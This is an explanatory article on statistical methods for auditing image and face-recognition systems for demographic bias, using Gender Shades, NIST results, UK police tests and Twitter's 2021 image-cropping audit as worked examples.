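| Nudity filter | False positive rate | A harmless picture vanishes |
| Age check | Adults refused and children admitted | Adults lose access, or children get it |

The National Physical Laboratory points out that when police search for an unknown suspect, a false positive affects someone whose picture is already in the database, rather than the person in the search photo. The harm therefore also depends on who is in the database and whose photos police search for.

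### Gaps, ratios and the worst group

A team can compare two groups' error rates by subtracting or dividing. Rates of 2 and 5 percent give a gap of 3 percentage points and a ratio of 2.5. If the team counts successes instead, the rates become 98 and 95 percent, so the gap is still 3 points but the ratio falls to 1.03.

When error rates are very low, the ratio between two groups' rates can make a gap look large while the difference makes it look small. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, discusses a matcher with a false match rate of 0.1 percent for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. It stresses that the higher rate is still only a tenth of one percent, and in a one-to-one check, such as unlocking a phone, the gap of 0.09 percentage points may indeed be small.

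In a search, though, the matcher compares one photo with everyone in a database, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If *f* is the false match rate and *N* the number of people in the database, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If a database holds 1,000 people from the same group as the person searched for, a false match rate of 0.01 percent per comparison means that about 10 percent of searches return a false match. At 0.1 percent, about 63 percent do, so a difference of 0.09 percentage points per comparison becomes a difference of more than 50 points per search. NIST gives this as its reason for caring about tiny rates, but warns that this calculation doesn't fit search programs that adjust their scores or skip most comparisons. A team therefore has to test the search itself.

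With more than two groups, auditors have to choose how to summarise the spread. Worst-group performance is the highest error rate in any group, and it suits a product that has to reach a minimum standard for everyone. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results for one-to-one matchers, also reports three ratios, dividing the worst rate by the best rate, the ordinary mean or the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* rates). It also reports the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality and which is 0 when all groups have the same rate.

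These summaries can give very different results. For the police matcher's false positive rates of 0.04, 4.0 and 5.5 percent, the worst rate is 138 times the best, 5.7 times the geometric mean and 1.7 times the ordinary mean. The ratio of 138 is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. The test had 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database. If white people accounted for a proportionate share of these, their rate of 0.04 percent represents about one false match, and one more would roughly halve the ratio. It is safer to publish the rate and the counts for every group and let readers calculate the ratios themselves.

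### *Gender Shades*

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known demonstration that an average can hide poor performance on a subgroup. It audited gender classifiers, programs that label a face female or male, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. The researchers worked outside these companies and saw only the classifiers' outputs.

"Gender Shades" found that existing test sets contained too few dark-skinned people. Light-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one set, published by the US government, and 86.2 percent of another. The researchers therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations lie near opposite ends of the skin tone range. A dermatologist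 made the final decision on each person's Fitzpatrick type. The researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker", so a label that was off by one type would rarely change a person's group. They took gender from names, titles and appearance.

| Share misclassified (%) | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
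| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

(The paper labels these figures as one minus the positive predictive value, which would mean the share of a classifier's verdicts that were wrong. But averaging the four groups by size gives the overall rate, so they must be the share of each group that the classifier got wrong.)

Microsoft's overall error rate of 6.3 percent is close to its rate for darker men but not for any other group. Splitting the results by one attribute helps only a little. Face++ misclassified 16.5 percent of darker people, but nearly all of those errors were on women. It did better on darker men than on any other group, although the 16.5 percent figure alone suggests a problem with dark skin in general.

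An overall error rate also depends on who is in the test set. Microsoft's classifier was wrong on 0.7 percent of lighter faces and 12.9 percent of darker ones. At those rates, the same classifier would have had an overall error rate of about 2.4 percent instead of 6.3 percent on a test set with 86.2 percent lighter faces.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality could explain the result, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin tones varied most. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker women there and nobody else. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the South African set had only about 27 lighter women. When a test finds no errors among *n* people, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, here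 11 percent. Buolamwini and Gebru also caution that skin tone itself may not be the cause, because it can correlate with face shape or with hair and dress that were rare in the training data.

### Where face matchers stand

The products tested in *Gender Shades* are long out of date, as a later repeat audit showed, and classifying gender is a different task from matching faces. NIST publishes results by group for each face-matching algorithm that developers submit. Its search test, as described in December 2025, runs 858,098 photos from visa-style applications against 727,975 photos taken at borders. The photos have no ethnicity labels, so NIST uses country of birth instead and chooses countries with little recent migration from other continents. The eight resulting groups are women and men from Eastern Europe, East Asia, South Asia and West Africa.

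NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2 percent of searches for East European women who aren't in the database return a false positive, and applies that threshold to everyone. NIST's examples include a false positive rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women, which would be about 40 percent of searches, and one about 19 times higher for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times that of East European women.

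These differences come partly from the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. A larger group has more chances of a false match. NIST corrects for this, approximately, by dividing each group's rate by the number of its members in the database. After this correction, the 200-fold difference for East Asian women shrinks to about 60-fold, and the 19-fold difference for West African women grows to about 50-fold. A team that skipped this step would conclude that the software handled East Asian women far worse than West African women, when most of that contrast came from the sizes of the two groups in the database.

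Splitting the groups by age as well widens the range of false match rates. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, gives rates for one algorithm from March 2023. The algorithm wrongly matched different Nigerian women over 65 in about 1 in 72 comparisons, and different Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about 1 in 16,000. The rate for the women was more than 200 times higher.

Across the leading algorithms, NIST finds much larger group differences in false positives than in false negatives. False positives are more common for women, for Asian and African faces, and for the old and the very young. Grother notes, however, that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. The choice of algorithm and version therefore matters a great deal. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports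 that British police were running version 5.5 of their matcher when 5.9 was current. The vendor says later upgrades have greatly reduced bias. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that gaps between groups are also falling in the newest age estimation algorithms.

### How many images a test needs

NIST can measure rare errors because it has hundreds of thousands of photos. An internal team may have a few hundred per group, and then chance can produce a gap or hide one. The usual 95 percent margin of error for the gap between two error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, measured on *n*₁ and *n*₂ images, is

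margin = 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

Suppose a model fails on 8 of 400 images in one group and 20 of 400 in the other. The failure rates are 2 and 5 percent, so the gap is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be much smaller than the team measured or almost twice as large.

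With 100 images per group, the same rates give 2 failures in one group and 5 in the other. The margin is now about 5 points, so the interval runs from −2 to 8. Because that range includes zero, the test doesn't show whether the groups differ. With so few failures the formula is rough, and an exact method or a Wilson-type interval is better. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

Audit teams benefit from calculating the sample size they need before they collect any images. If the true rates in two groups are 2 and 5 percent, a test with 100 images per group has about a 20 percent chance of finding a statistically significant gap. With 400 images per group, the chance is about 64 percent, and reaching the customary 80 percent takes nearly 600.

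For a cropper tested on pairs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of pairs in which it chose the face from one group and *n* is the number of pairs. Yee and colleagues mention a Twitter user who ran 92 trials on the company's cropper with a standard set of face photos. An unbiased cropper could easily have chosen one group in anywhere from 40 to 60 percent of those trials. Twitter's own audit needed far more pairs to detect a modest preference.

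All these formulas assume that the images are independent, which isn't true if people appear more than once. A matcher that fails on someone's first photo is likely to fail on the second. With *m* photos per person and a correlation *r* between results for the same person, *n* images carry roughly as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) images of different people. If a group has four images of each of 100 people and *r* is 0.5, its 400 images are equivalent to about 160 images of different people.

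The police matcher's false positive rate of 9.9 percent for Black women came from photos of 60 women, with about ten searches each. Treating every search as independent gives a margin of about 2.4 points, while treating each woman as a single observation gives about 7.6. The right margin lies between the two, and with either one the rate is well above the 0.4 percent for Black men. A team can estimate the margin with the bootstrap, which means drawing people at random from its test set, with repeats, recalculating the gap, and doing this a few thousand times to see how much the gap varies.

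### The cost of many subgroups

*Gender Shades* is a strong argument for splitting results finely, but every split makes the groups smaller and adds more tests. Two genders, ten skin tones and four age bands make 80 cells. If the model treats everyone identically and the team tests whether each cell differs from the overall rate at the usual 5 percent level, about 4 cells will look significant by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98 percent.

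Picking out the worst cell has the same problem. If the true error rate is 5 percent in every cell and each cell has 100 images, the worst of the 80 cells will typically have a measured error rate of about 11 percent. A team that reports this as its worst-group error rate more than doubles the true figure. The simplest protection is to collect new images for that cell and measure again.

A team can also avoid most of the problem by choosing its main tests in advance. If users have complained about how the model treats dark-skinned women, the team writes down its plan to compare them with everyone else before running the model, then tests that one difference at the 5 percent level. It can still look through the other subgroups, but it treats any gap it finds there as a lead to test on fresh data.

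If a team does want to test all 80 cells, it can correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by 80, which lowers the threshold for each cell from 0.05 to 0.000625. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, but each cell needs about three times as many images for a margin of the same width. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. The team sorts the 80 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position *k* where the p-value is no bigger than 0.05 × *k*/80, and treats the gaps up to and including that position as real. On average, no more than about 5 percent of those gaps will be false.

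The National Physical Laboratory warns that corrections for multiple comparisons make it easier to miss a real difference, and it applied none in its test of the police matcher. This is a serious drawback in a bias audit, because a missed gap continues to affect users, while a false alarm wastes some of the team's time. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore better for a first search through many subgroups, followed by a retest, and Bonferroni for a claim the company intends to publish as settled.

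### Borrowing strength for small subgroups

Some cells will be too small to measure alone. Merging them is one answer: three bands of skin tone instead of ten would leave 24 cells. Another is a regression model that uses all the images at once. It treats the log-odds of an error, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as a sum:

baseline + gender effect + skin tone effect + age effect + the cell's own deviation

The first four parts need only 14 numbers for all 80 cells, so even a nearly empty cell gets a prediction from the people who share its gender, skin tone or age. A multilevel model then pulls each cell's measured rate towards that prediction, and pulls harder when the cell is small. Roughly,

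estimate = *w* × measured rate + (1 − *w*) × predicted rate, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

The model learns *k* from the data, and *k* is small when the cells' true error rates are far from their predictions. Suppose *k* is 40 and the model predicts an error rate of 8 percent for older women with the darkest skin. If the team measured 3 errors in 10 images, a rate of 30 percent, the estimate is about 12 percent. If the team measured the same rate in a larger sample, with 120 errors in 400 images, the estimate is 28 percent.

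Smoothing the estimates can hide the kind of result that *Gender Shades* uncovered. Face++ misclassified 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, 6.0 percent of lighter-skinned women and 0.7 percent of darker-skinned men. If the effects of gender and skin tone simply added up, the error rate for darker-skinned women would have been about 6 percent, but it was 34.5 percent. The statistical model used in an audit should therefore include terms for combinations of attributes, such as gender and skin tone, and the team should publish the raw count for each combination beside the smoothed estimate.

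### A clear gap and a gap that matters

Statistical significance depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the gap. With a million images per group, error rates of 2.0 and 2.1 percent differ by far more than is likely by chance, but few users would notice. In a small test, a gap that would harm many people can fail to reach significance.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test of live face recognition software, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. The software recognised 94 percent of Black men on the watchlist and 86 percent of white men. These were the highest and lowest rates among the ethnicity and gender groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test had 51 Black men and 86 white men, who walked past the cameras repeatedly. If each man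 counts as one observation, which is cautious, the gap is 8 percentage points with a margin of error of about 10, so the result is consistent with no gap or with a gap of 15 points. At the same threshold, with a watchlist of 180,000 images, only three volunteers triggered a false alert.

The laboratory nevertheless classed the software as equitable at that threshold, because its criteria count any difference that isn't significant as equitable. This rule makes a smaller test easier to pass. The laboratory treats significant differences more sensibly, by considering whether they have consequences for people. For false alerts, it refers to police guidance that suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000. At a lower threshold, with a watchlist of 18,000, the software failed because the differences between groups were significant and the worst-affected group's false alert rate was above 1 in 1,000.

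A better rule is for the team to decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable, then compare the whole confidence interval with that limit. If the limit is 1 point, an interval from −0.3 to 0.6 would pass and one from 2 to 4 would fail. The earlier interval of 0.5 to 5.5 is good evidence that a gap exists, but it includes values on both sides of the limit, so the team needs more images to find out whether the gap exceeds 1 point.

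Setting the limit requires a judgement about harm. NIST notes that a person may only have to try again if an entry system fails to recognise them, while a false match at a stadium or a pharmacy could get an innocent person thrown out. The number of uses also matters. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says police run about 25,000 face searches of their national database a month, so each percentage point of error affects about 250 searches a month. Trained staff check the results before anyone acts on them, which reduces the harm from each error, but the laboratory's tests did not measure by how much.

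## Twitter's audit of its image cropping model

Twitter tested its cropper for bias twice. The first test, before the 2018 launch, found none. The second found that the cropper favoured women over men and white people over Black people. Twitter published the second test in May 2021, two weeks after it dropped the cropper for single photos in its phone app. The two results are consistent, because the first test was too small to reliably detect preferences of the size that the second one found.

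### How the cropper worked

Before 2018, Twitter used a face detector that centred each preview on the most prominent face. In a blog post that year, Twitter said it was giving this up because many photos have no faces, and because the detector missed some real faces and sometimes detected faces where there were none. If it found nothing, the software cropped to the centre of the photo, which could look awkward.

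The new cropper used a saliency model to predict where people would look. Researchers measure this with eye trackers, which record the points in a picture where a person's eyes rest. People look mostly at faces, text and animals, but also at other objects and high-contrast areas.

The best saliency models, which are neural networks, were too slow for a site that received millions of photos a day. Twitter's engineers therefore ran several large networks on a set of images and trained a smaller one to imitate their scores, a technique called knowledge distillation. They also trained it on some third-party eye-tracking data. Then they pruned it, removing the parts that took a lot of computing and added little accuracy. Distillation and pruning together made cropping ten times faster.

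The deployed model was a smaller copy of large networks that had learned from people's eye movements. A preference for certain faces could have come from the people in the eye-tracking studies, the pictures they looked at, the large networks or the process of shrinking them. Twitter did not analyse the training data in its 2021 audit, as Wired's *Twitter's Photo Crop Algorithm Favors White Faces and Women* (2021) notes, so the results don't show which of these was the source.

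Once the model had scored the grid of points on a photo, the software cut out a rectangle of the right shape, centred on the highest-scoring point. If the rectangle ran over the edge of the photo, the software moved it back inside.

The best-known picture from the complaints was a tall image with Barack Obama's face at one end, Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, and white space between them. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, give its size as 583 by 3,000 pixels. For a preview whose height was 0.56 times its width, the software kept a full-width strip 326 pixels high, about a ninth of the picture. If the highest-scoring point was 2,600 pixels down, the strip ran from 2,437 to 2,763. Each face was more than 800 pixels high, so the preview could show only part of one face and none of the other.

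The cropper no longer had a separate step for finding people. It selected a face only if some point on that face scored higher than everything else in the photo, including any text or logos.

### The complaints and the pre-launch test

According to The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its ‘racist’ image cropping algorithm*, the complaints began by accident when Colin Madland, a white PhD student, was posting about a fault in Zoom. The video-call software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face and had erased him from the call. Madland posted a picture of the two of them, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland.

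Other users then made pictures to test the cropper. Höppner (2020), in *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?*, describes how the programmer Tony Arcieri posted collages of Obama and McConnell with the faces in different positions. Gizmodo (2020) reported that the preview repeatedly showed McConnell. Moving the faces ruled out the explanation that the cropper simply tended to select the top of a picture, but it couldn't rule out an effect of something particular to those two portraits, such as the lighting or McConnell's tie. Twitter's chief design officer, Dantley Davis, tested his own pictures and got mixed results. Other users complained that the cropper had focused on women's chests or legs, but Twitter did not find this pattern when it later checked 100 photos per gender.

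That weekend Vinay Prabhu, a researcher who studies algorithmic bias, ran the 92 trials mentioned earlier. He used standardised portraits from the Chicago Face Database, and the cropper chose the Black face in 52 of the 92 pictures. Prabhu told VentureBeat (*Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*) that people were already using this ratio as proof that the cropper wasn't racist. The ratio didn't prove this, because a result of 56.5 percent with a margin of error of about 10 points is consistent with anything from a slight preference for white faces to a strong preference for Black ones.

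Twitter first responded that it had tested the cropper before launch, and on 1 October 2020 it described how. The team had compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian faces, and male faces with female ones. For each pair of groups, they ran 200 trials. In each trial, they combined two faces into one image in random order, ran the model, and recorded which face had the highest-scoring point. They found no racial or gender bias. Twitter conceded that it should have published the method at launch so that outsiders could repeat the test.

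The test's design was sound, and the 2021 audit used nearly the same one. But Twitter gave no counts, so outsiders can't tell whether the model favored the white face in 100 or 110 of the 200 trials that paired white and Black faces. Twitter also didn't name the source of the photos. The test didn't separately compare Black women with white women, the pairing in which the later audit found its largest racial gap within one gender.

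### The WikiCeleb photographs

For the 2021 audit, Yee and colleagues built a dataset called WikiCeleb from photos of people who have Wikipedia pages. In November 2020 they collected 4,073 photos, along with the gender and ethnic group that Wikidata listed for each person. They sorted the ethnic groups into broader races based on US census categories and dropped any ethnic group with fewer than 40 people. If Wikidata listed more than one ethnic group for someone, they picked one at random. Finally, they dropped every combination of race and gender with fewer than 100 photos.

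That left 2,788 photos, according to the paper: 621 of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men. Other researchers can recount the groups using the data preparation notebook in the paper's accompanying code, Twitter's *image-crop-analysis*.

Twitter sorted people into races more crudely than the labels "Black" and "white" suggest. In the supplement to *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Birhane, Prabhu and Whaley list the rules they found in Twitter's notebook. "Black" meant African Americans and Yoruba people, a West African ethnic group. "White" covered ten groups, including Serbs, Ukrainians, Greeks, Armenians, Albanians, English people and American Jews. The rules had no entry for white Americans in general, so most of them were probably missing. Comparing Black and white people in WikiCeleb may therefore also mean comparing photos from different countries,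 with different photographers and styles.

Yee and colleagues suggest skin tone as a better label for future work. They had hoped to use the *Gender Shades* portraits but could not because of a licensing problem.

### What the auditors measured

The auditors compared all six pairs of the four groups. For each pair, they picked one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side, and ran the model on the result. If one photo was shorter, they filled the empty space with black. They counted a group as favoured when its photo contained the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair.

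Most of the pictures users had complained about were tall, with one face above the other. The auditors therefore also joined some photos vertically and found that the score maps were almost the same as before.

The audit tested the model and the argmax rule, but not the resulting previews. A wide preview of a side-by-side picture may show both people, whichever one has the highest-scoring point. Nearly symmetrical scores also led to a centre crop. A result of 57 percent therefore means that the highest-scoring point fell on one group's photo 57 percent of the time, not that the other person was missing from 57 percent of previews.

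### The results and the limit

Twitter reported four main results as distances from 50 percent. The cropper favoured women over men by 8 points and white people over Black people by 4. The racial preference was 7 points among women and 2 among men. The table adds the two largest preferences that the paper and Wired give for single pairs of groups. Its last column divides the share for the group that lost more often by the share for the group that won:

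ratio = (1 − *p*) / *p*

| Comparison | Share for the favoured group (*p*) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 58% | 0.72 |
| White over Black people | 54% | 0.85 |
| White over Black women | 57% | 0.75 |
| White over Black men | 52% | 0.92 |
| White women over white men | 62% | 0.61 |
| White women over Black men | 63.5% | 0.57 |

None of these comparisons meets demographic parity exactly, but no real system would, so the verdict depends on how much deviation the auditor allows. A common limit is 0.8, from a rule of thumb in US employment law for comparing hiring rates between groups. By this standard, the overall racial preference passes at 0.85, while the preference for white women over Black women fails at 0.75. With a limit of 0.9, both would fail and only the comparison between white and Black men would pass. With a limit of 0.7, the racial comparisons among women and overall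 would both pass, as would the overall preference for women.

The limit of 0.8 was meant for employment decisions, each of which matters a great deal to one person, so it isn't necessarily the right limit for photo previews. A single crop matters much less, but the cropper made millions a day.

The preference for white people was more than three times as large among women as among men, so the overall figure of 4 points understates the problem for Black women.

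### How much the two tests could detect

Twitter did not publish estimates of how likely the pre-launch test was to find a real preference, or of how well the 2021 results apply to people outside WikiCeleb. The estimates below are rough calculations from the published numbers and do not come from Twitter.

In a test of 200 pairs, an unbiased cropper will usually choose each group between 43 and 57 percent of the time. A preference is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if one group wins about 57 percent of the pairs or more. If the true preference is 54 percent, as in the overall racial comparison, the measured result will vary around 54 with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The chance that it reaches the cut-off of 56.9 is

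P(*Z* > (56.9 − 54) / 3.5) ≈ 0.20

where *Z* follows the standard normal distribution. A 200-pair test would therefore find this preference about one time in five.

The test was more likely to detect the preference for women because it was larger. If the true preference was 58 percent, the test had about a 62 percent chance of detecting it. If the race and gender tests were independent, the team would have missed both preferences about 30 percent of the time. The team was therefore quite likely to find no bias even if the cropper was as biased before launch as it was in 2021. The team may also have used different photos, on which the cropper had no preference.

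To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 54 percent preference, the team would have needed

*n* ≈ ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.498) / 0.04)² ≈ 1,200 pairs

Here 1.96 is for the 5 percent significance level, 0.84 is for the 80 percent chance of detection, and 0.04 is the difference between a 54 percent preference and an even split. The square root of 0.54 × 0.46 is 0.498. The formula assumes that nobody appears in more than one pair. About 400 pairs would have been enough to detect a 57 percent preference.

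The 2021 audit made 10,000 draws for each pair of groups, but it used far fewer photos than that because the auditors drew the same ones many times. In the comparison of white and Black women, each white woman appeared in about 47 pairs and each Black woman in about 16.

Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of 1 point, which is how much the result would typically change if they drew another 10,000 pairs from the same photos. It doesn't cover the chance that WikiCeleb happened to contain unusual people. If a few of the 213 white women had very eye-catching photos, those photos would win repeatedly, and drawing more pairs wouldn't correct for that.

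The Mann–Whitney test, a standard way to compare two groups by matching every member of one with every member of the other, gives a margin for new people. If the groups have *m* and *n* members and don't really differ, the variance of the measured share is

(*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)

For 621 Black women and 213 white women, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.3 points and a 95 percent margin of error of about 4.5 points. For 1,348 Black men and 606 white men, the margin is about 2.8 points. These margins are rough because the formula assumes that a photo's score doesn't depend on the photo next to it, which isn't quite true here.

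With these margins, the preference for white women over Black women is probably real, but its size is uncertain, between about 2.5 and 11.5 points. The ratio would be 0.90 at the low end and 0.63 at the high end, so the audit doesn't show whether the cropper passes the 0.8 limit for women. The preference for white men over Black men is 2 points with a margin of 2.8, which is consistent with no preference. The gender result is much more certain. Among white people, the cropper favoured women by 12 points, with a margin of about 4.5.

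Even these margins depend on treating the notable people in WikiCeleb as a random sample, and nobody has shown that the cropper handled ordinary users' photos the same way.

### Two tests for a cause

The auditors then tested whether two changes to the procedure would affect the preferences. In one, they scaled every photo to a height of 256 pixels before joining the pairs, in case one group had larger photos. They drew 5,000 pairs for each comparison, and the results were about the same, so differences in photo size were not the cause.

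The resizing test also indicates that the black areas added beside shorter photos in the main audit probably didn't cause the preferences. Light skin stands out against black, so these areas could have affected the results. Photos resized to equal height didn't need them, and the preferences remained.

In the other variant, the model scored each photo alone. The auditors then paired every photo from one group with every photo from another and counted the one with the higher top score as the winner. The preference for women over men stayed about the same. But the preference for white women over Black women shrank, and the racial preference among men reversed, with Black men now winning more often than white men.

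If the model had favoured white men because of something in their own photos, such as their faces, clothes or backgrounds, it should have still favoured them when it scored those photos alone. The reversal suggests that the racial preference depended partly on what else was in the picture. The preference for women remained, so its source was more likely in the women's photos.

The original preference among men was only 2 points, so a small change was enough to reverse it. However, both versions of the test used the same photos, so chance in who is included in WikiCeleb can't easily explain the change.

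Scoring photos separately may also have unintentionally made the scores depend on the backgrounds. According to Prabhu and colleagues, Twitter's model was a smaller version of DeepGaze II, a network that divides a fixed total of probability among all the points in a picture. If Twitter's version did the same, a face on an empty background would get a high top score when scored alone because nothing else in the picture would take much of the total. Differences in top scores between photos would then partly reflect how plain the backgrounds were. The auditors could have checked this by placing each photo beside the same neutral picture, so that every face shared the total with the same content.

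### The contrast hypothesis

Yee and colleagues suggest that the model favoured areas of high contrast, and they offer several observations in support. This is plausible because high contrast draws people's eyes, and the model had learned to imitate where people look.

Twitter's auditors looked through the photos and saw that most had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out more than dark skin. They also saw that the highest-scoring point was sometimes on a person's eye. Most people's eyes are fairly dark, so they contrast more with light skin. In a small extra test, the cropper favoured Asian people over Black people 62 percent of the time and over white people 60 percent of the time, each with a margin of error of 4 points. The auditors think this may be because Asian people tend to have darker eyes than white people but similar skin tones. They left this result out of their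 main findings because they had few photos of Asian people.

To explain the gender gap, Twitter's team points to earlier research which found that women's faces have more contrast than men's, partly because of make-up. The model's scores are consistent with this. Women's photos tended to have higher top scores than men's, but the median scores, which describe a typical point in a photo, did not differ in the same way. The model apparently rated a few points in women's photos as very striking and scored the rest much as it did in men's.

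The evidence for the racial part is weaker. The auditors cite the separate-scoring test, which showed that the surroundings matter, but each photo kept its own background in that test. If light skin won because it stood out against a dark background in the same photo, white men should still have won. The result better fits a version of the hypothesis in which a face has to stand out from the whole joined picture, including the other person.

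Yee and colleagues also cite Prabhu's 92 trials, which used faces on plain white backgrounds. If contrast is the cause, a white background should help dark-skinned faces, and the cropper chose the Black face in 52 of the 92 trials. But an unbiased cropper would produce a result at least this far from even about one time in four, so the result is weak evidence about contrast. When Prabhu and colleagues later tested 3,000 pictures made from the same database, with white space between the faces, Twitter's model favoured white people among both women and men. They also found that changing the background or lighting could change the results radically, which suggests that contrast plays some part, though perhaps not in the simple way the auditors proposed.

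The auditors call their explanations "only suggestive and not conclusive". The top score in a photo can come from the background or from text on clothing instead of the face. A few such photos in one group could make the model appear to favour that group's faces. The auditors also did not study whether the eye-tracking data reflected a preference. If the people in those studies looked longer at light-skinned faces, the model could have learned to score those faces higher, regardless of contrast.

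A deeper problem is that the auditors observed contrast without changing it. Race, skin tone, background, eye colour and photographic style all vary together in WikiCeleb, so any of them could explain the results. A direct test would put the same face on dark, grey and white backgrounds and see whether its score changed. Another would edit the face itself, as the winner of a Twitter contest did later in 2021.

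Yee and colleagues argue that even if contrast fully explains the unequal treatment, it wouldn't excuse it. Photography has a long history of equipment and standards designed around light skin. Cropping a Black user's face out of a preview does the same harm whether or not the software was responding to contrast.

### How argmax enlarges a small difference

The argmax rule cropped the picture around the person with the highest score, however small the lead. Yee and colleagues call the result argmax bias. They found that scores for different people in the same picture usually differed only slightly.

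A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the top scores in two groups both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Group A has a mean of 101.25 and group B a mean of 98.75, a difference of 2.5, or a quarter of a standard deviation. If the software compares one random person from each group and always picks the higher score, the chance that it picks the person from group A is

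Φ(0.25 / √2) ≈ 0.57

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The square root of 2 appears because both scores vary. A difference of 2.5 percent in the average score has become a preference of 57 to 43, the same size as the cropper's preference for white women over Black women.

Now suppose that the software picks at random, with chances in proportion to the scores. A person with a score of 102 beside a person with a score of 98 would get the crop 51 percent of the time. Across the two groups, people from group A would win about

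101.25 / (101.25 + 98.75) ≈ 50.6 percent

of the time. The scores are the same as before, but the gap between the groups' selection rates is a little over 1 point instead of 14.

The benefit of sampling depends on how widely the scores vary. In this example, the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean. If it were three tenths of the mean and the groups still differed by a quarter of a standard deviation, argmax would again pick group A 57 percent of the time, while sampling would pick it about 52 percent of the time. Sampling also has drawbacks, since the same photo could get a different crop each time and some crops would land on a dull part of the picture.

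Argmax can't create a preference between groups whose scores follow the same distribution, because each would then be chosen half the time. It helps explain why a preference was large, but not why it favoured women or white people. To explain that, the auditors would need to find out why the scores differed.

The argmax rule may have mattered most for the gender gap, because it uses only the top score, and women's photos had higher top scores but not higher median scores. A rule that used scores from the whole photo might have shown a smaller preference for women. The auditors could have tested this on the photos they already had.

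Argmax also crops a given photo the same way every time someone posts it. Yee and colleagues describe a picture of several AI researchers in which the top-scoring point put the crop on the bottom half, while the second-best point, with almost the same score, would have put it on the top half. If a popular account shares such a picture, millions of people may see the same person in the preview and never learn that another crop scored almost as high. The auditors suspect that viewers come to associate the picture, and the event it shows, with the person in the preview, but they say that user studies would have to confirm this.

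The paper does not estimate how much of the cropper's 8-point preference for women or 4-point preference for white people came from argmax rather than from the model's scores. The auditors could have measured this by taking the scores from the joined photos, picking a winner by sampling instead of argmax, and comparing the two sets of results.

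## Changing one attribute at a time

In all comparisons of real photos, as in Twitter's audit, the groups also differ in lighting, pose, hair and clothing, so a gap between them is only a correlation. An auditor can avoid this problem with a controlled edit, which changes one attribute of a picture and leaves everything else as it was. If the model's score changes, the edit caused the change.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that the two approaches can give conflicting results for the same model. They re-examined the parliamentary portraits in *Gender Shades*, where almost none of the lighter-skinned women have short hair. A classifier that mistook short-haired women for men would therefore make most of those mistakes on darker-skinned women, even if it ignored skin colour.

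Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers and tested them on a copy of the portrait set. Darker-skinned women had the highest error rate, as in the original study. The researchers then tested the same classifiers on generated faces matched on other attributes, and found biases linked to gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but not to skin colour.

The first result suggests adding dark-skinned women to the training data, and the second suggests adding women with short hair. The two results are compatible, because the classifiers did fail more often on the darker-skinned women in the portraits, whatever the reason. The experiment covered only the researchers' own classifiers, so it doesn't show why the commercial products in *Gender Shades* failed.

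### The paired effect

The effect of an edit is the mean change in the model's score between the two versions of each image. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, used this measure at Google to test a smile detector. If *s* is the model's score, *xᵢ* is an original image and *xᵢ*′ is its edited version, then for *n* images

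effect = (1/*n*) × Σ [ *s*(*xᵢ*′) − *s*(*xᵢ*) ]

Suppose a team darkens the skin in four portraits and runs a cropper on both versions.

| Face | Original score | Score with darker skin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 60 | −2 |
| B | 48 | 47 | −1 |
| C | 71 | 66 | −5 |
| D | 55 | 55 | 0 |

The effect is −2 points. The original scores differ by up to 23 points between faces, but those differences cancel out because the team compares each face only with itself.

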